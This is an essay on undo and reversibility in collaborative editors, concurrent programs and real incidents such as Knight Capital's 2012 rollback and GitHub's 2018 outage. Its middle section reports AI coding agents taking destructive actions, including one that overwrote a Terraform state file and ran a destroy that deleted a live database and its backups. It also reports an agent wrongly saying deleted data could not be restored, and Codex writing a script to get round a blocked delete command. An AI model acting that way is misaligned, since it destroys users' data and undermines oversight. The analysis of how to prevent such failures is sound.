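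Prakash and Knister give a counterexample to schemes of this kind, including an earlier one that Berlage co-wrote. A circle has radius 6. One operation doubles the radius to 12, and a second sets it to 4. The inverse of the first operation halves the radius, so undoing only that operation gives a radius of 2, which the circle never had. Undoing the second operation then gives 12, because its inverse restores the radius that the operation replaced. Undoing the second operation first gives 12 and then 6, the original radius. Under Prakash and Knister's rules, the two operations conflict because they concern the same circle, so the second has to be undone first.

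Deciding which edits should conflict is harder for text. Prakash and Knister built their method into DistEdit, a toolkit for group text editors, and at first treated edits to the same or neighbouring characters as conflicting. This never gave a wrong result, but it annoyed people. Suppose Ann deletes a run of characters one at a time and Bob then types something just after the gap. Ann cannot undo her last deletion because it conflicts with Bob's edit, and she cannot undo the earlier ones because each conflicts with the next.

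So they tried swapping the order of neighbouring edits. If someone deletes "b" and then "c" from "abcd", leaving "ad", undoing both deletions should restore "abcd". But under each of the two plausible rules for swapping a deletion with an insertion at the same position, one of the two possible undo orders produced "acbd". One rule failed even when the last deletion was undone first, the usual order, which any single-user editor gets right.

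Once both letters are gone, they have the same position number, which no longer shows that "b" came before "c". Prakash and Knister therefore gave every edit a *locator*, a marker for its point in the text. Locators stay in order even when several share a position. They removed most of the conflicts, but not those where one person writes a string and another changes it. In these cases DistEdit reports the conflict, skips the edit and lets the user go on to the next older one.

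Prakash and Knister also proved that if the functions for swapping and inverting edits have certain properties, the result of selective undo is always equivalent to a history in which the undone edits never happened. Both rules that produced "acbd" lacked one of these properties, although each passed the obvious test that swapping two edits leaves the final text unchanged.

*A Constraint-based Approach for Generating Transformation Patterns* (2015) calls this general approach "swap then undo" and lists later methods, such as ANYUNDO-X and COT, that can undo any operation. The problem is still partly unsolved for shared data structures in general. *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* (2026), which lets designers define what counts as a conflict for each data type, leaves a general procedure for selective undo and redo to future work.

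### What the undo button does in current editors

Most people press undo rather than pick an edit from a list, so the program has to determine which edit to take back. *Global undo* takes back the most recent edit by anyone, while *local undo* takes back the user's own most recent edit.

Stewen and Kleppmann (2024), in *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers*, tested Google Sheets, Google Slides, the online versions of Excel and PowerPoint, Figma and Miro. When two users changed different objects, all six programs used local undo, which reverses only the user's own changes. They think this is because people can be expected to know only about their own changes. If Alice recolours a shape on one slide and Bob then recolours one on another, a global undo by Alice, which reverses the latest change by anyone, would undo Bob's. Alice would see nothing happen, and Bob would see his work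 disappear for no apparent reason.

Global undo also has a technical problem when each person's device keeps its own copy of the document. An edit made earlier on another device can arrive late, so the devices may disagree about which edit is the latest. Prakash and Knister had run into both problems with DistEdit thirty years before. They found global undo useful mainly when a whole group wanted to return to an earlier version, or when everyone was looking at the same part of the document and taking turns to edit.

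Local undo skips other people's edits when it chooses *what* to undo, but it can still wipe them out. Suppose a rectangle is black, Alice paints it red, Bob paints it green, and then Alice presses undo:

| Rule | Colour after Alice's undo |
|---|---|
| Global undo | Red |
| Local undo, as in five of the six programs | Black |
| No undo after someone else has changed the same object, as in Miro | Green |
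| The result if Alice had never painted it | Green |

Local undo restores the colour from before Alice's edit and so removes Bob's green. Stewen and Kleppmann accept this because they want undo to be predictable for the person who presses it. They also want any number of undos followed by the same number of redos to leave the document unchanged, since people often undo to look at an old version and then redo. In this example, Alice's redo restores Bob's green.

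Their algorithm handles a single shared value, such as a colour or a spreadsheet cell. Each device keeps the history of operations on that value, and every operation points to those it overwrote. Pressing undo adds a "restore" operation, which names one of the user's own edits and means "show what was here just before that edit". Redo adds another restore operation, which names the undo. In the example:

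1. Alice sets red.
2. Bob sets green.
3. Alice's undo restores what was there before operation 1, which is black.
4. Alice's redo restores what was there before operation 3, which is green.

If two people set different colours at the same moment, the document keeps both until someone overwrites them, and a later undo can bring both back. Stewen and Kleppmann wrote a prototype with 30 tests and planned to add the method to Automerge, a software library for shared documents. They expect the method to work for lists and maps too if each entry counts as a separate value.

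An older design gives each edit a counter that determines whether it is visible. This works badly for local undo. To turn the rectangle black, Alice's undo has to hide Bob's edit as well as hers. If Bob then presses undo, the rectangle should return to red, its color before his edit, so his undo has to make Alice's edit visible again.

That last case is odd under any design. Alice and Bob have each made one change and undone it, yet the rectangle is red instead of black. If Bob had pressed undo first, the rectangle would have gone from green to red, and Alice's undo would then have turned it black.

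### A, B, undo A, undo B

The general rule is simple if each operation has an inverse that works in every state. Doing A, then B, then undoing A, then undoing B returns to the start exactly when A and B commute. To see why, write A(s) for the result of doing A in state s, and suppose that the four operations do lead back to s:

```
B⁻¹(A⁻¹(B(A(s)))) = s
    A⁻¹(B(A(s)))  = B(s)       (do B on both sides)
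        B(A(s))   = A(B(s))    (do A on both sides)
```

The last line means that both orders give the same result from s. Each line also implies the one above it, so the proof works in both directions.

Counters are easy to undo because addition commutes. Adding 5, adding 3, subtracting 5 and subtracting 3 always gives back the original number. Stewen and Kleppmann cite a theorem by Stephen Dolan about data types whose copies on different devices always agree once they have received the same operations. If undo has to restore such a data type to an earlier state, the data type can consist only of counters. Stewen and Kleppmann get around the theorem by restoring only the value that users see, while the history underneath keeps growing.

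Rotations have exact inverses but generally do not commute. Imagine a box on a table with three arrows fixed to it, pointing right, away from you and up. Turn A rotates the box 90 degrees about the left-right axis, so that the arrow pointing away points up. Turn B rotates it 90 degrees about the axis running away from you, so that whatever points up then points right. Both axes stay fixed in the room.

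| Arrow at the start | After A | After B | After undoing A | After undoing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Down | Towards you | Towards you |
| Away | Up | Right | Right | Up |
| Up | Towards you | Towards you | Up | Left |

None of the arrows is back where it began. The four turns have rotated the box 120 degrees about a diagonal axis, and repeating them twice more would bring it back. Undoing B before A would have restored it in the first round.

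For turns of any angle a about two perpendicular axes, multiplying out the four rotations gives the net turn T:

cos(T/2) = 1 − 2 sin⁴(a/2).

When a is 90 degrees, the right-hand side is 1/2, so T/2 is 60 degrees and T is 120 degrees. When a is a small angle e in radians, the left side is about 1 − T²/8 and the right side is about 1 − e⁴/8, so T is about e².

The error therefore shrinks much faster than the turns do. With turns of 1 degree, or about 0.0175 radians, each round leaves the box about 0.017 degrees off. But the errors are all about the same axis and in the same direction, so they add up. After 57 rounds the box is off by about 1 degree, and after a little over 5,000 it is off by 90. A check that allows an error of a tenth of a degree per round would pass every round.

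This drift comes entirely from the order, since every undo is an exact inverse of its own turn. The cancellation fees in the first section, by contrast, build up because each compensation falls slightly short.

### Undoing the consequences first

Strict last-first order prevents these errors, but it also makes Alice wait for Bob even when their edits are unrelated. *Reversing an Imperative Concurrent Programming Language* (2022) contrasts this order with *causal-consistent reversibility*, the rule from the first section that allows undoing a step after undoing everything that depended on it.

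Danos and Krivine introduced the idea in *Reversible Communicating Systems* (2004), using a formal notation for processes that run at the same time and communicate. They showed that a process can take back a step exactly when doing so leads to a "causally equivalent past". Such a past may put independent steps in a different order from the one in which they happened, but it keeps the same dependencies between steps.

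In *A Theory of Reversibility for Erlang*, Lanese, Nishida and colleagues (2018) studied part of Erlang, a programming language in which processes interact only by sending messages. They proved that a step can be undone if and only if its consequences have been undone first. They define a *consequence* of a step as a later step that could happen only after it. For example, reading a message is a consequence of its delivery, and everything a process does is a consequence of its creation.

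Like Prakash and Knister's, the proof swaps neighbouring steps that are independent and cancels a step against its undo when the two are side by side. Suppose that every consequence of step a has been undone. Each consequence can move along the history until it is next to its own undo, and the two cancel. The steps that remain after a are independent of it, so a can move to the end, where its inverse is safe to run.

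Messages also raise the problem that DistEdit had with positions. If a process sends the same acknowledgement twice, the text does not show which delivery to undo, so Lanese and colleagues give every message a unique identifier.

In one of their examples, a server answers a request from one client and later answers a second client. Rolling back the second client to a point before its request takes back the request, the server's work on it and the reply. The first client keeps its answer, and the server keeps its record of having sent it. Undoing in strict last-first order would take back the same steps, along with anything unrelated that the first client had done in the meantime.

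Taking back the *first* client's request undoes more. The server has to undo its own steps in reverse order, including its reply to the second client. The second client then loses a good answer and goes back to waiting, even though its request had nothing to do with the first one, except that the same server handled it afterwards. The rule treats every step of a process as dependent on the earlier ones, because any step *might* have used what came before.

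Tracking dependencies more finely can save some of this work. In *Fine-grained Causal Reversibility for Asynchronous Channel-based Programming*, Oguchi, Yuen and colleagues (2026) study programs in the language Go, whose processes often communicate through shared queues. In their example, one process keeps sending 0 and another keeps sending 1 to the same queue. A third divides 2 by each number it receives, so a 0 causes an error. Someone looking for the bug wants to take back the 0 and leave the 1s alone, but because the queue is ordered, they cannot undo sending the 0 until the 1s behind it are gone. Oguchi and colleagues let independent messages change places in the queue. They prove that this never leads to a process state the program could not have reached by running forwards, and that a rollback then undoes no more than it must. Their model assumes queues of unlimited length, which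 real Go programs do not have.

Some good work is lost even if the dependencies are correct. If Alice adds a paragraph with a false claim and Bob spends an hour improving its wording, taking back the paragraph also removes Bob's work. In the rectangle example, Bob's green painted over Alice's red, so under the causal rule Alice cannot undo the red while the green remains. Miro follows this rule and blocks the undo. The other five programs allow it and remove Bob's colour along with Alice's.

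The rule also protects only against dependencies that the system tracks. Prakash and Knister describe one author who changes the abstract of a paper and another who reads the new abstract and then edits a different section. A designer could treat the second edit as dependent on the first, but the system would then block the first author from undoing a change they could easily reverse by retyping. Prakash and Knister agree with Gregory Abowd and Alan Dix that a system should not block an undo whose effect users could achieve by ordinary editing. The undo therefore succeeds, and the other section may still rely on the version of the abstract that was undone.

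## Knight Capital and a coding agent's cleanup: two reversals that caused damage

When the editor ran an outdated undo on "the cats", it deleted a space. The same kind of mistake can do far more damage, as it did in two cases where the undo would have been safe a little earlier. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital removed newly installed code to stop a fault, and the fault spread to more of its servers. In February 2026 the developer Alexey Grigorev let an AI coding agent delete some surplus cloud resources, and the deletion took down a live website and its database.

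### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's platform and filled each by sending one or more "child" orders to the exchanges. The fullest public account of what went wrong is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the agency's case against Knight. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC press release, 2013).

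The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new scheme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for it. A *flag*, a yes-or-no setting, controlled when SMARS used this code. Knight reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, and it meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.

| Step | Its undo | What the undo assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In 2003 Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers | Switch Power Peg on again | The code still works |
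| 2. In 2005 Knight moves Power Peg's share counter to an earlier point in SMARS | Move the counter back | Someone remembers that Power Peg needs it |
| 3. From 27 July 2012 Knight installs the new code, but on only seven of eight servers | Remove the new code | No incoming order has the flag set |
| 4. On 1 August orders with the flag arrive | Stop these orders | Staff know that the flag matters |
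| 5. The eighth server trades without limit | Get the exchange to cancel the trades | Prices have moved far enough for its rules to allow this |
| 6. Staff remove the new code from the seven servers | Install it again | Staff realise that removing it made things worse |

Step 2 made step 1 unsafe to undo. The counter had stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once a parent order was complete. Moving the counter disabled that limit, and Knight did not retest Power Peg. Nobody used Power Peg, so the defect did no harm for seven years.

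In step 3, a technician did not copy the new code to one server, and nobody checked. Knight had spread the installation over several days, which often helps people catch mistakes, but this one could hardly show up until orders for the new scheme arrived. The first signs came on 1 August, before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails, starting at about 8:01 a.m., that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

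When trading began at 9:30, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74.

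### Removing the code made it worse

Staff searched for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Two facts are enough to explain why:

| | No orders with the flag | Orders with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | Normal trading | Power Peg trades without limit |
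| New code | Normal trading | The new scheme works |

The seven servers started in the top left. Installing the new code moved them to the bottom left, and the arrival of flagged orders moved them to the bottom right. Removing the code then moved them to the top right, where the old code received flagged orders, the only bad combination. Knight could have gone back safely by stopping the flagged orders before removing the code. The orders came after the new code and depended on it, so under the last-step-first rule Knight had to stop them first.

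Removing the software from the seven servers fully reversed its installation there. But the state also included the orders coming in from outside, which had changed since the installation.

It is unclear how much of the loss came from the removal, because the SEC's findings don't include when it happened or how many trades followed. They also describe the 212 orders as received before the market opened, which is hard to reconcile with a removal that made *additional* incoming orders misfire after trading had begun.

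Knight could not take back most of the trades. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Even in those six, it cancelled only trades that reached price limits, which Mondo Visione lists. Wizzard Software had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose to $14.76, but the exchange cancelled only trades at $4.68 or more. Mary Schapiro, then SEC chair, defended fixed rules for cancelling trades because they gave the market certainty, as CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012) reports. The SEC found that some of those on the other side of Knight's trades had got better prices because of its mistake and others had got worse ones.

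Knight could then only compensate for its accidental purchases by selling the shares at a loss. It put that loss at $440 million the next day, as Popper (2012) reported in *The New York Times*. The SEC later put it at more than $460 million.

### Terraform: a command that depends on a file

Grigorev's incident involved Terraform, a HashiCorp tool for setting up servers, databases and networks. Users write configuration files describing the resources they want. The `plan` command lists the changes needed to match the files, and `apply` makes them.

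Terraform also keeps a *state file*. As HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains, this file links each entry in the configuration to a real object, such as the server with a particular ID. By default, Terraform stores it in the folder where the user runs the command. Despite its name, the file is only a record of part of the state. Copying an old state file into the folder changes nothing in the cloud, but it does change what Terraform will do next.

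Terraform's `destroy` command deletes resources, and its confirmation prompt includes the sentence "There is no undo." HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure* calls the command "the inverse of terraform apply" because it removes everything listed in the state file and leaves other resources alone. So it is an inverse only if the state file lists what the user wants to remove.

Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data and machine learning. Its course platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. The incident began at about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026, when Grigorev was using Claude Code to help move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The steps below are drawn from Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and Rootly's interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

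| Step | Its undo | What the undo assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grigorev adds the new website to the Terraform project that runs the course platform | Move the website to its own project | Someone can still tell the two sets of resources apart |
| 2. On a new laptop without the state file, Claude runs `apply`, and Terraform starts building duplicates | Delete the duplicates by ID, or run `destroy` | For `destroy`, the state file lists only the duplicates |
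| 3. Claude deletes duplicates one by one with AWS's own tool | Create them again | Nobody needed anything stored in them |
| 4. Claude unpacks an archive from the old laptop, which replaces the state file | Put the newer state file back | Someone has noticed the swap and kept a copy |
| 5. Claude runs `destroy` | Rebuild the system and restore the data from a backup | The backups have survived |

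Claude had advised against step 1, but Grigorev went ahead to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month by sharing a project. In step 2, he expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. The state file was still on the old laptop, so Terraform had no record that the course platform existed. Claude was running in a mode that skips permission requests, and by the time Grigorev stopped it, Terraform had created some duplicate resources.

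Grigorev told Claude to leave the live system alone during the cleanup, delete only the new resources and show a list first. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform folder so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice that Claude had unpacked it over the current folder. Claude then suggested `destroy` as a cleaner method because Terraform had created the duplicates, and Grigorev let it go ahead.

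```
before the swap:  destroy = delete the duplicates
after the swap:   destroy = delete the course platform
```

At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the machines that ran the site. Grigorev writes that it removed more than the duplicates, but it may not have removed any duplicates at all. The old state file predated them, so if `destroy` works as HashiCorp describes, it should have left them in place.

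Fortune (2026) traces the incident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake caused the duplicates, but `destroy` could not have touched the course platform while the right state file was missing. Running `destroy` became dangerous when Claude put that file back, which would normally count as repairing the first mistake.

### Backups that disappeared with the database

Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. The event log listed that night's backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on it. AWS support confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots.

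According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, when a user deletes a database, AWS also deletes its automated backups in the same region unless the user chooses to keep them. AWS never deletes snapshots the user made by hand, and it offers to take a final one before the deletion. In *AWS RDS aurora cluster / instance*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user named Hannes had asked for a Terraform setting to keep the automated backups of a related AWS database, because the default was to remove them immediately.

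The way to undo the deletion of a database is to restore a backup. These backups protected Grigorev against a bad edit or a failed disk, but not against the deletion of the database, because that step deleted the backups too. A check only for a recent backup would have found one a second before the deletion and allowed it.

Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill. Support staff found a copy that he could not see and took about 24 hours to make it available. The restored database had 1,943,200 rows in its table of course answers alone. According to AWS's documentation, customers cannot recover deleted automated backups, but support might be able to recover a database for up to six days after the deletion request. So the data could be recovered, but Grigorev did not know that and could not do it alone.

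Two months later, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a storage volume belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the volume held both the live data and the backups, and the hosting company's interface let a single call delete everything without confirmation. PocketOS eventually got the data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, which warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account.

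People can also mistake a reversible action for an irreversible one. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin and told him that he could not restore it. But Replit's checkpoints had survived, and they reversed the deletion, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026).

Grigorev's new backups do not depend on the database or on Terraform. A nightly job also builds a fresh database from the latest automated backup and runs a simple query on it to check whether the restore works.

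### Right target, wrong target

In Grigorev's case, the meaning of the command changed. `destroy` deletes everything in the state file, so its target can change when the file does, just as the target of HEAD~1 changed in the Git experiment. Deleting the duplicates by their AWS IDs avoided this problem, because an ID refers to the same server whichever state file is in the folder.

Claude had already overwritten the state file when it suggested `destroy`, so the command was wrong from the start. The reasoning that "Terraform created these, so Terraform can remove them" was out of date because it applied to the old state file.

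Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers they intended to change. But going back to the old code was harmless only while no order had the flag set. That was still the case when the installation began on 27 July, but on 1 August some orders had the flag set.

IT Brew quotes Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC, who recommends that scripts write an "undo file" containing either the original state or the exact inverse operation. A file that listed the IDs of the duplicates would have protected Grigorev. Even a file with the right code and the right seven servers would not have helped Knight, because running it would have caused the same damage.

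### What would have caught each mistake

According to the SEC, Knight could have prevented the original fault by checking the installation a second time, setting up alerts based on the 97 emails, or testing Power Peg in 2005. The emails could also have prevented the bad rollback, because anyone who had read them would have had a reason to ask what Power Peg was before putting the old code back.

Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. The SEC says that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to do this. The firm could also have linked its limits to an automatic stop. Many of the unwanted shares went into an internal account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. An automatic stop would have worked both before and after the rollback, because it does not depend on diagnosing the fault.

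The easiest precaution would have been to use a new flag. The old code would presumably have ignored it, so neither the forgotten server nor the rollback could have activated Power Peg.

Reading the list of planned deletions might have prevented the damage in Grigorev's case. Terraform's `destroy` normally shows everything it is about to delete and waits for someone to type "yes", and the live database would have been on the list. Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips this confirmation. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* also describes how to preview the deletions with `plan -destroy` and how to restrict the command to a named resource.

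Terraform also guards against outdated plans. A user can save the output of `plan`, including any deletions, and run it later with `apply`. The saved plan records the state file's *lineage*, an identifier shared by all versions of that file, and its *serial*, a number that rises with each new version. Terraform won't run the plan unless both still match, as a reply to kansberry explains in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*.

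The state file on the new laptop had started from nothing, so its lineage differed from that of the archived file. If Claude had saved a cleanup plan before the swap, Terraform would have rejected it afterwards. But `destroy` does not accept a saved plan and uses whichever state file is in place when it runs. Comparing a plan with the state file also can't catch a plan made after the swap, because that plan matches the wrong file.

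Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared online storage, so a new laptop can no longer start with an empty one. This prevents the duplicates that made a cleanup necessary, but it does not make `destroy` any safer, because the command now always refers to the live system. To reduce that risk, he gave the new website its own Terraform project and turned on deletion protection for the database. AWS now refuses to delete the database until someone turns the protection off. Because this setting belongs to the database, it works no matter which state file a command reads.

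### Were these just ordinary mistakes?

One could describe both incidents without any talk of reversibility. Knight forgot a server, and Grigorev gave an agent too much freedom.

Knight's rollback would have been dangerous even if the technician had updated all eight servers. If staff had then removed the new code because of some unrelated bug, orders with the flag would have activated Power Peg on all eight. The forgotten server explains why Knight needed a rollback that morning.

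*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay on Kitchen Soap, a blog about running large websites, argues that the SEC's findings don't explain the accident. The findings list the rules Knight broke and the things it failed to do, but not why its decisions seemed sensible at the time. The essay points out that Knight's controls would have counted as adequate by the SEC's standard the day before. It also argues that the rollback was unsurprising, since going back to the last version that worked is a normal response to trouble with new code. I think the strongest reason not to treat the rollback as mere carelessness is that Knight's staff followed a habit that usually works.

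The essay quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who told the SEC that in many accidents each component works as expected but the components interact in unexpected ways. Min and Borch apply a related theory, Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", to automated trading. Perrow argues that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact unexpectedly and leave people little time to step in. He adds that safety measures can make the problem worse by creating new interactions, which fits Knight's rollback well. But "unavoidable" seems too strong, since a new flag would have prevented this interaction.

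When an AI agent causes damage, the usual rival explanation is permissions. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and caused an outage, according to TechTarget. Amazon replied, in a statement printed in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It added that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. Too little is public to say whether the deletion relied on anything that had changed. Permissions explain much of the PocketOS case, where the agent used a token that gave more access than the company had realised.

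Tom's Hardware attributes Grigorev's incident to improper supervision, and Grigorev largely agrees. He told Rootly that he does not blame Claude and that the agent should not have been able to reach the live database. He thinks blocking individual commands is not enough, and described a case in which the coding agent Codex was not allowed to run a delete command and wrote a Python script that did the same thing.

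Keeping the agent away from the live system would have prevented the damage, but having it ask for permission might not have. Grigorev saw that Claude was going to run `destroy` and thought it was a good idea. He knew what the command did, but because he did not know about the swap, he did not know which file it would read. He says that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the live system's state file into that folder and then run `destroy`.

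## GitHub's 2018 outage: a reversal that stopped being possible

On 21 October 2018 GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, lost the network link to its main data centre for 43 seconds. In response, software moved the site's databases to the other coast of the United States. Moving them back took most of the next day, and service returned to normal after 24 hours and 11 minutes, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018). Unlike Knight's staff, whose undo had made things worse, GitHub's engineers refused to run the obvious undo because they saw that it would destroy data.

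### How the databases moved

GitHub stores most of its data other than code, including issues, comments and logins, in clusters of MySQL database servers. *MySQL High Availability at GitHub* (GitHub, 2018), published four months before the outage, explains that each cluster has one *primary*, the only server that accepts writes. The other servers are *replicas*, which copy the primary's changes and answer requests to read data. If the primary fails, a program called Orchestrator promotes a replica to replace it. This *failover* usually interrupted writes for only 10 to 13 seconds.

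When a data centre loses its connection, the servers inside can still reach each other, so they cannot detect which side has been cut off. GitHub therefore ran copies of Orchestrator at several sites and let them act only by majority. During the break, the copies on the West Coast and in an East Coast cloud formed a majority and promoted servers on the West Coast, as GitHub had configured them to do.

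Meanwhile, programs inside the isolated data centre kept writing to the old primaries for a few seconds. GitHub had listed this in June as a case its design did not handle. It was working on a way to shut down an isolated primary from inside the same data centre, but it thought that ruling the problem out completely would have very serious drawbacks.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 October, 22:52 | The link fails, and the primaries move to the West Coast |
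| 22:54 | Alerts begin |
| 23:02 | Engineers find many clusters in an unexpected arrangement |
| 23:13 | They call in database engineers and look for a way back |
| 23:19 | They pause some background work to protect data |
| 22 October, 00:41 | Recovery from backups is under way |
| 06:51 | Several East Coast clusters are restored and copying new data from the West |
| 11:12 | All primaries are back on the East Coast |
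| 16:24 | The replicas have caught up |
| 23:03 | GitHub has worked through the backlog |

### Why nobody could simply switch back

Until the West Coast primaries accepted writes, GitHub could have switched back just by sending traffic to the old primaries again. It would have lost no data, including the few seconds of writes that existed only in the East.

In practice, this chance hardly existed. The old primaries were unreachable while the link was down, and GitHub's applications began writing to the West as soon as the link came back. The first alerts came two minutes after the link failed.

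From then on, each site held writes that the other lacked, a situation known as *split brain*. Staying in the West put a few seconds of East Coast writes at risk, a fixed number that came to 954 on one of GitHub's busiest clusters. Switching back put at risk everything users had saved since the break, an amount that grew every minute. GitHub's entry for 23:13 gives it as nearly 40 minutes of writes, but only 21 minutes had passed by GitHub's own timestamps, so the figure probably describes a slightly later moment.

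Combining the two sets of writes is hard because they can contradict each other. For instance, each site may have given the next free ID number to a different new record. According to *Split-Brain 101*, a guide from the database services company Percona, someone has to check the rows one by one and decide which to keep based on business rules.

### Data before speed

GitHub could not leave the primaries in the West either, because most database calls from its East Coast applications now had to cross the country, and the applications could not handle the delay. Shlomi Noach, a database engineer at GitHub, wrote in *Un-split brain MySQL via gh-mysql-rewind* (2019) that the company had expected a split brain after such a failover but had not expected to have to move the primaries back East.

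GitHub wanted to undo the move without losing the later writes, much like someone who wants to remove an agent's edit but keep a colleague's. It rebuilt the East Coast databases from backups, copied the new West Coast data into them and only then moved the primaries back. During this work, pages that wrote to the databases were slow, and many users could not use the service at all. GitHub said its highest priority was the integrity and confidentiality of users' data, and it judged the long disruption worth it. It did not estimate how much the disruption harmed users, so an outsider cannot check that judgment. But the disruption was temporary, and discarding the later writes might have permanently lost some users' work.

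GitHub also saved the logs of the East Coast writes that had never reached the West Coast. Its staff worked out which writes they could add automatically and which they had to ask users about. Some users had already repeated the lost actions.

The backups were at most four hours old, and GitHub tested restoring them every day. But it had never had to rebuild a whole cluster from backups, and loading several terabytes took hours. Noach's team later built a tool, gh-mysql-rewind, that avoids the reload. MySQL numbers every transaction, so if the old primary has transactions 1 to 5042 and the new one shares only 1 to 5000, the tool must undo 5001 to 5042. MySQL's log contains each changed row before and after the change, which is enough to reverse these transactions, newest first. The old primary can then rejoin as a replica and copy the transactions it missed.

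The time this undo takes depends mainly on how much the two sites differ, not on the size of the database. According to Noach's slides for *MySQL Un-split brain aka Move Back in Time via gh-mysql-rewind*, the aim was to recover in minutes instead of hours. However, the tool silently ignores changes to table structure and works on only one server at a time.

GitHub also planned to stop Orchestrator from promoting primaries in another region. There would then be no such promotion to undo, but an outage would last longer if a whole region really failed.

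### The deadline for a whole sequence

Suppose each step in a sequence can be undone only for a limited time. A step taken at time t with a reversal window of length w must be undone by the deadline t + w. If undoing steps takes no time, the whole sequence can be undone only until the earliest deadline.

| Step | Taken at | Window | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | hour 0 | 24 hours | hour 24 |
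| B | hour 10 | 2 hours | hour 12 |
| C | hour 20 | 24 hours | hour 44 |

Each step is reversible when someone takes it. But the earliest deadline for undoing a step is hour 12, and the sequence isn't complete until hour 20, so no one can ever undo all three. A whole sequence is reversible only if every step can still be undone when the sequence ends.

Returning to the start becomes impossible at hour 12, when nobody is doing anything. A check that runs only when an agent proposes a step does not run then. When it runs on C at hour 20, it shows that C can be undone for a full day.

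After hour 12, if B doesn't depend on A, one can still undo A until hour 24 and leave B in place. If B does depend on A, one can't undo A either, although A's own window is open for another 12 hours.

Changing the order can help. If C happens at hour 10 and B at hour 20, the deadlines for undoing them are hour 24 for A, hour 34 for C and hour 22 for B. That leaves two hours after the last step to undo everything. So if the steps can go in any order, it makes sense to take the one with the shortest window last.

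### When undoing takes time

Real undos take time, and the undo of the earliest step has to wait for all the others. If u is the time an undo takes, and each undo must begin before its deadline, the rollback has to start by

```
the smallest value, over all steps, of
    t + w − (sum of u for all later steps)
```

Suppose B also has a 24-hour window, so the deadlines are hours 24, 34 and 44. Undoing C takes 3 hours and undoing B takes 2, so the undo of A begins 5 hours into the rollback. The rollback therefore has to start by hour 19. But C does not happen until hour 20, so there is no way to undo all three steps, even though each has a 24-hour window and takes only a few hours to undo.

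Limiting the time each undo takes does not solve this, because the times add up over a run, just as the costs do. If 50 steps each take up to half an hour to undo and are undone in reverse order, the first step may wait 24.5 hours for its undo to start, which is too long for a one-day window even if the run itself was instant. Undoing unrelated steps at the same time would shorten the wait.

People also need time to notice the problem, and their estimates of u can be wrong. At 06:51 GitHub's engineers expected to recover in about two hours, because they assumed the new databases would keep catching up at a steady rate. Then users in Europe and the United States started work and added more writes. The replicas caught up more than nine hours after the engineers made that estimate.

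### Clock, use and storage

The model assumes w is known, but w is known in advance only when the window closes after a fixed time. Other windows close because people keep using the system or because the computer runs out of room for undo records.

| What closes the window | Is the deadline known in advance? | What can keep it open |
|---|---|---|
| The clock | Yes, if someone has recorded it | Whoever sets the limit can extend it |
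| Use by others | No, it depends on what they do | Stopping new writes, or copying them to the old system too |
| Lack of storage | No, it depends on the size of later records | More space, or refusing new work |

Some steps can be reversed only for a limited time. A backup can be restored only until its retention period ends, and a payer can cancel some payments only until they settle. GitHub ran into such a limit during its recovery. At 23:19 it had paused several jobs, including the delivery of *webhooks*, messages that inform other programs about events on GitHub. Resuming delivery the next day did not fully undo the pause, because messages over a maximum age were dropped. GitHub lost about 200,000 of more than five million messages before anyone noticed, then paused delivery again and raised the limit.

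Sometimes the time limit on reversing a step is only a convention. In rfxn's *action tiers*, the documentation for a security tool, an operator has 15 minutes to veto a new firewall block. After that the block counts as committed, though the block itself hasn't changed.

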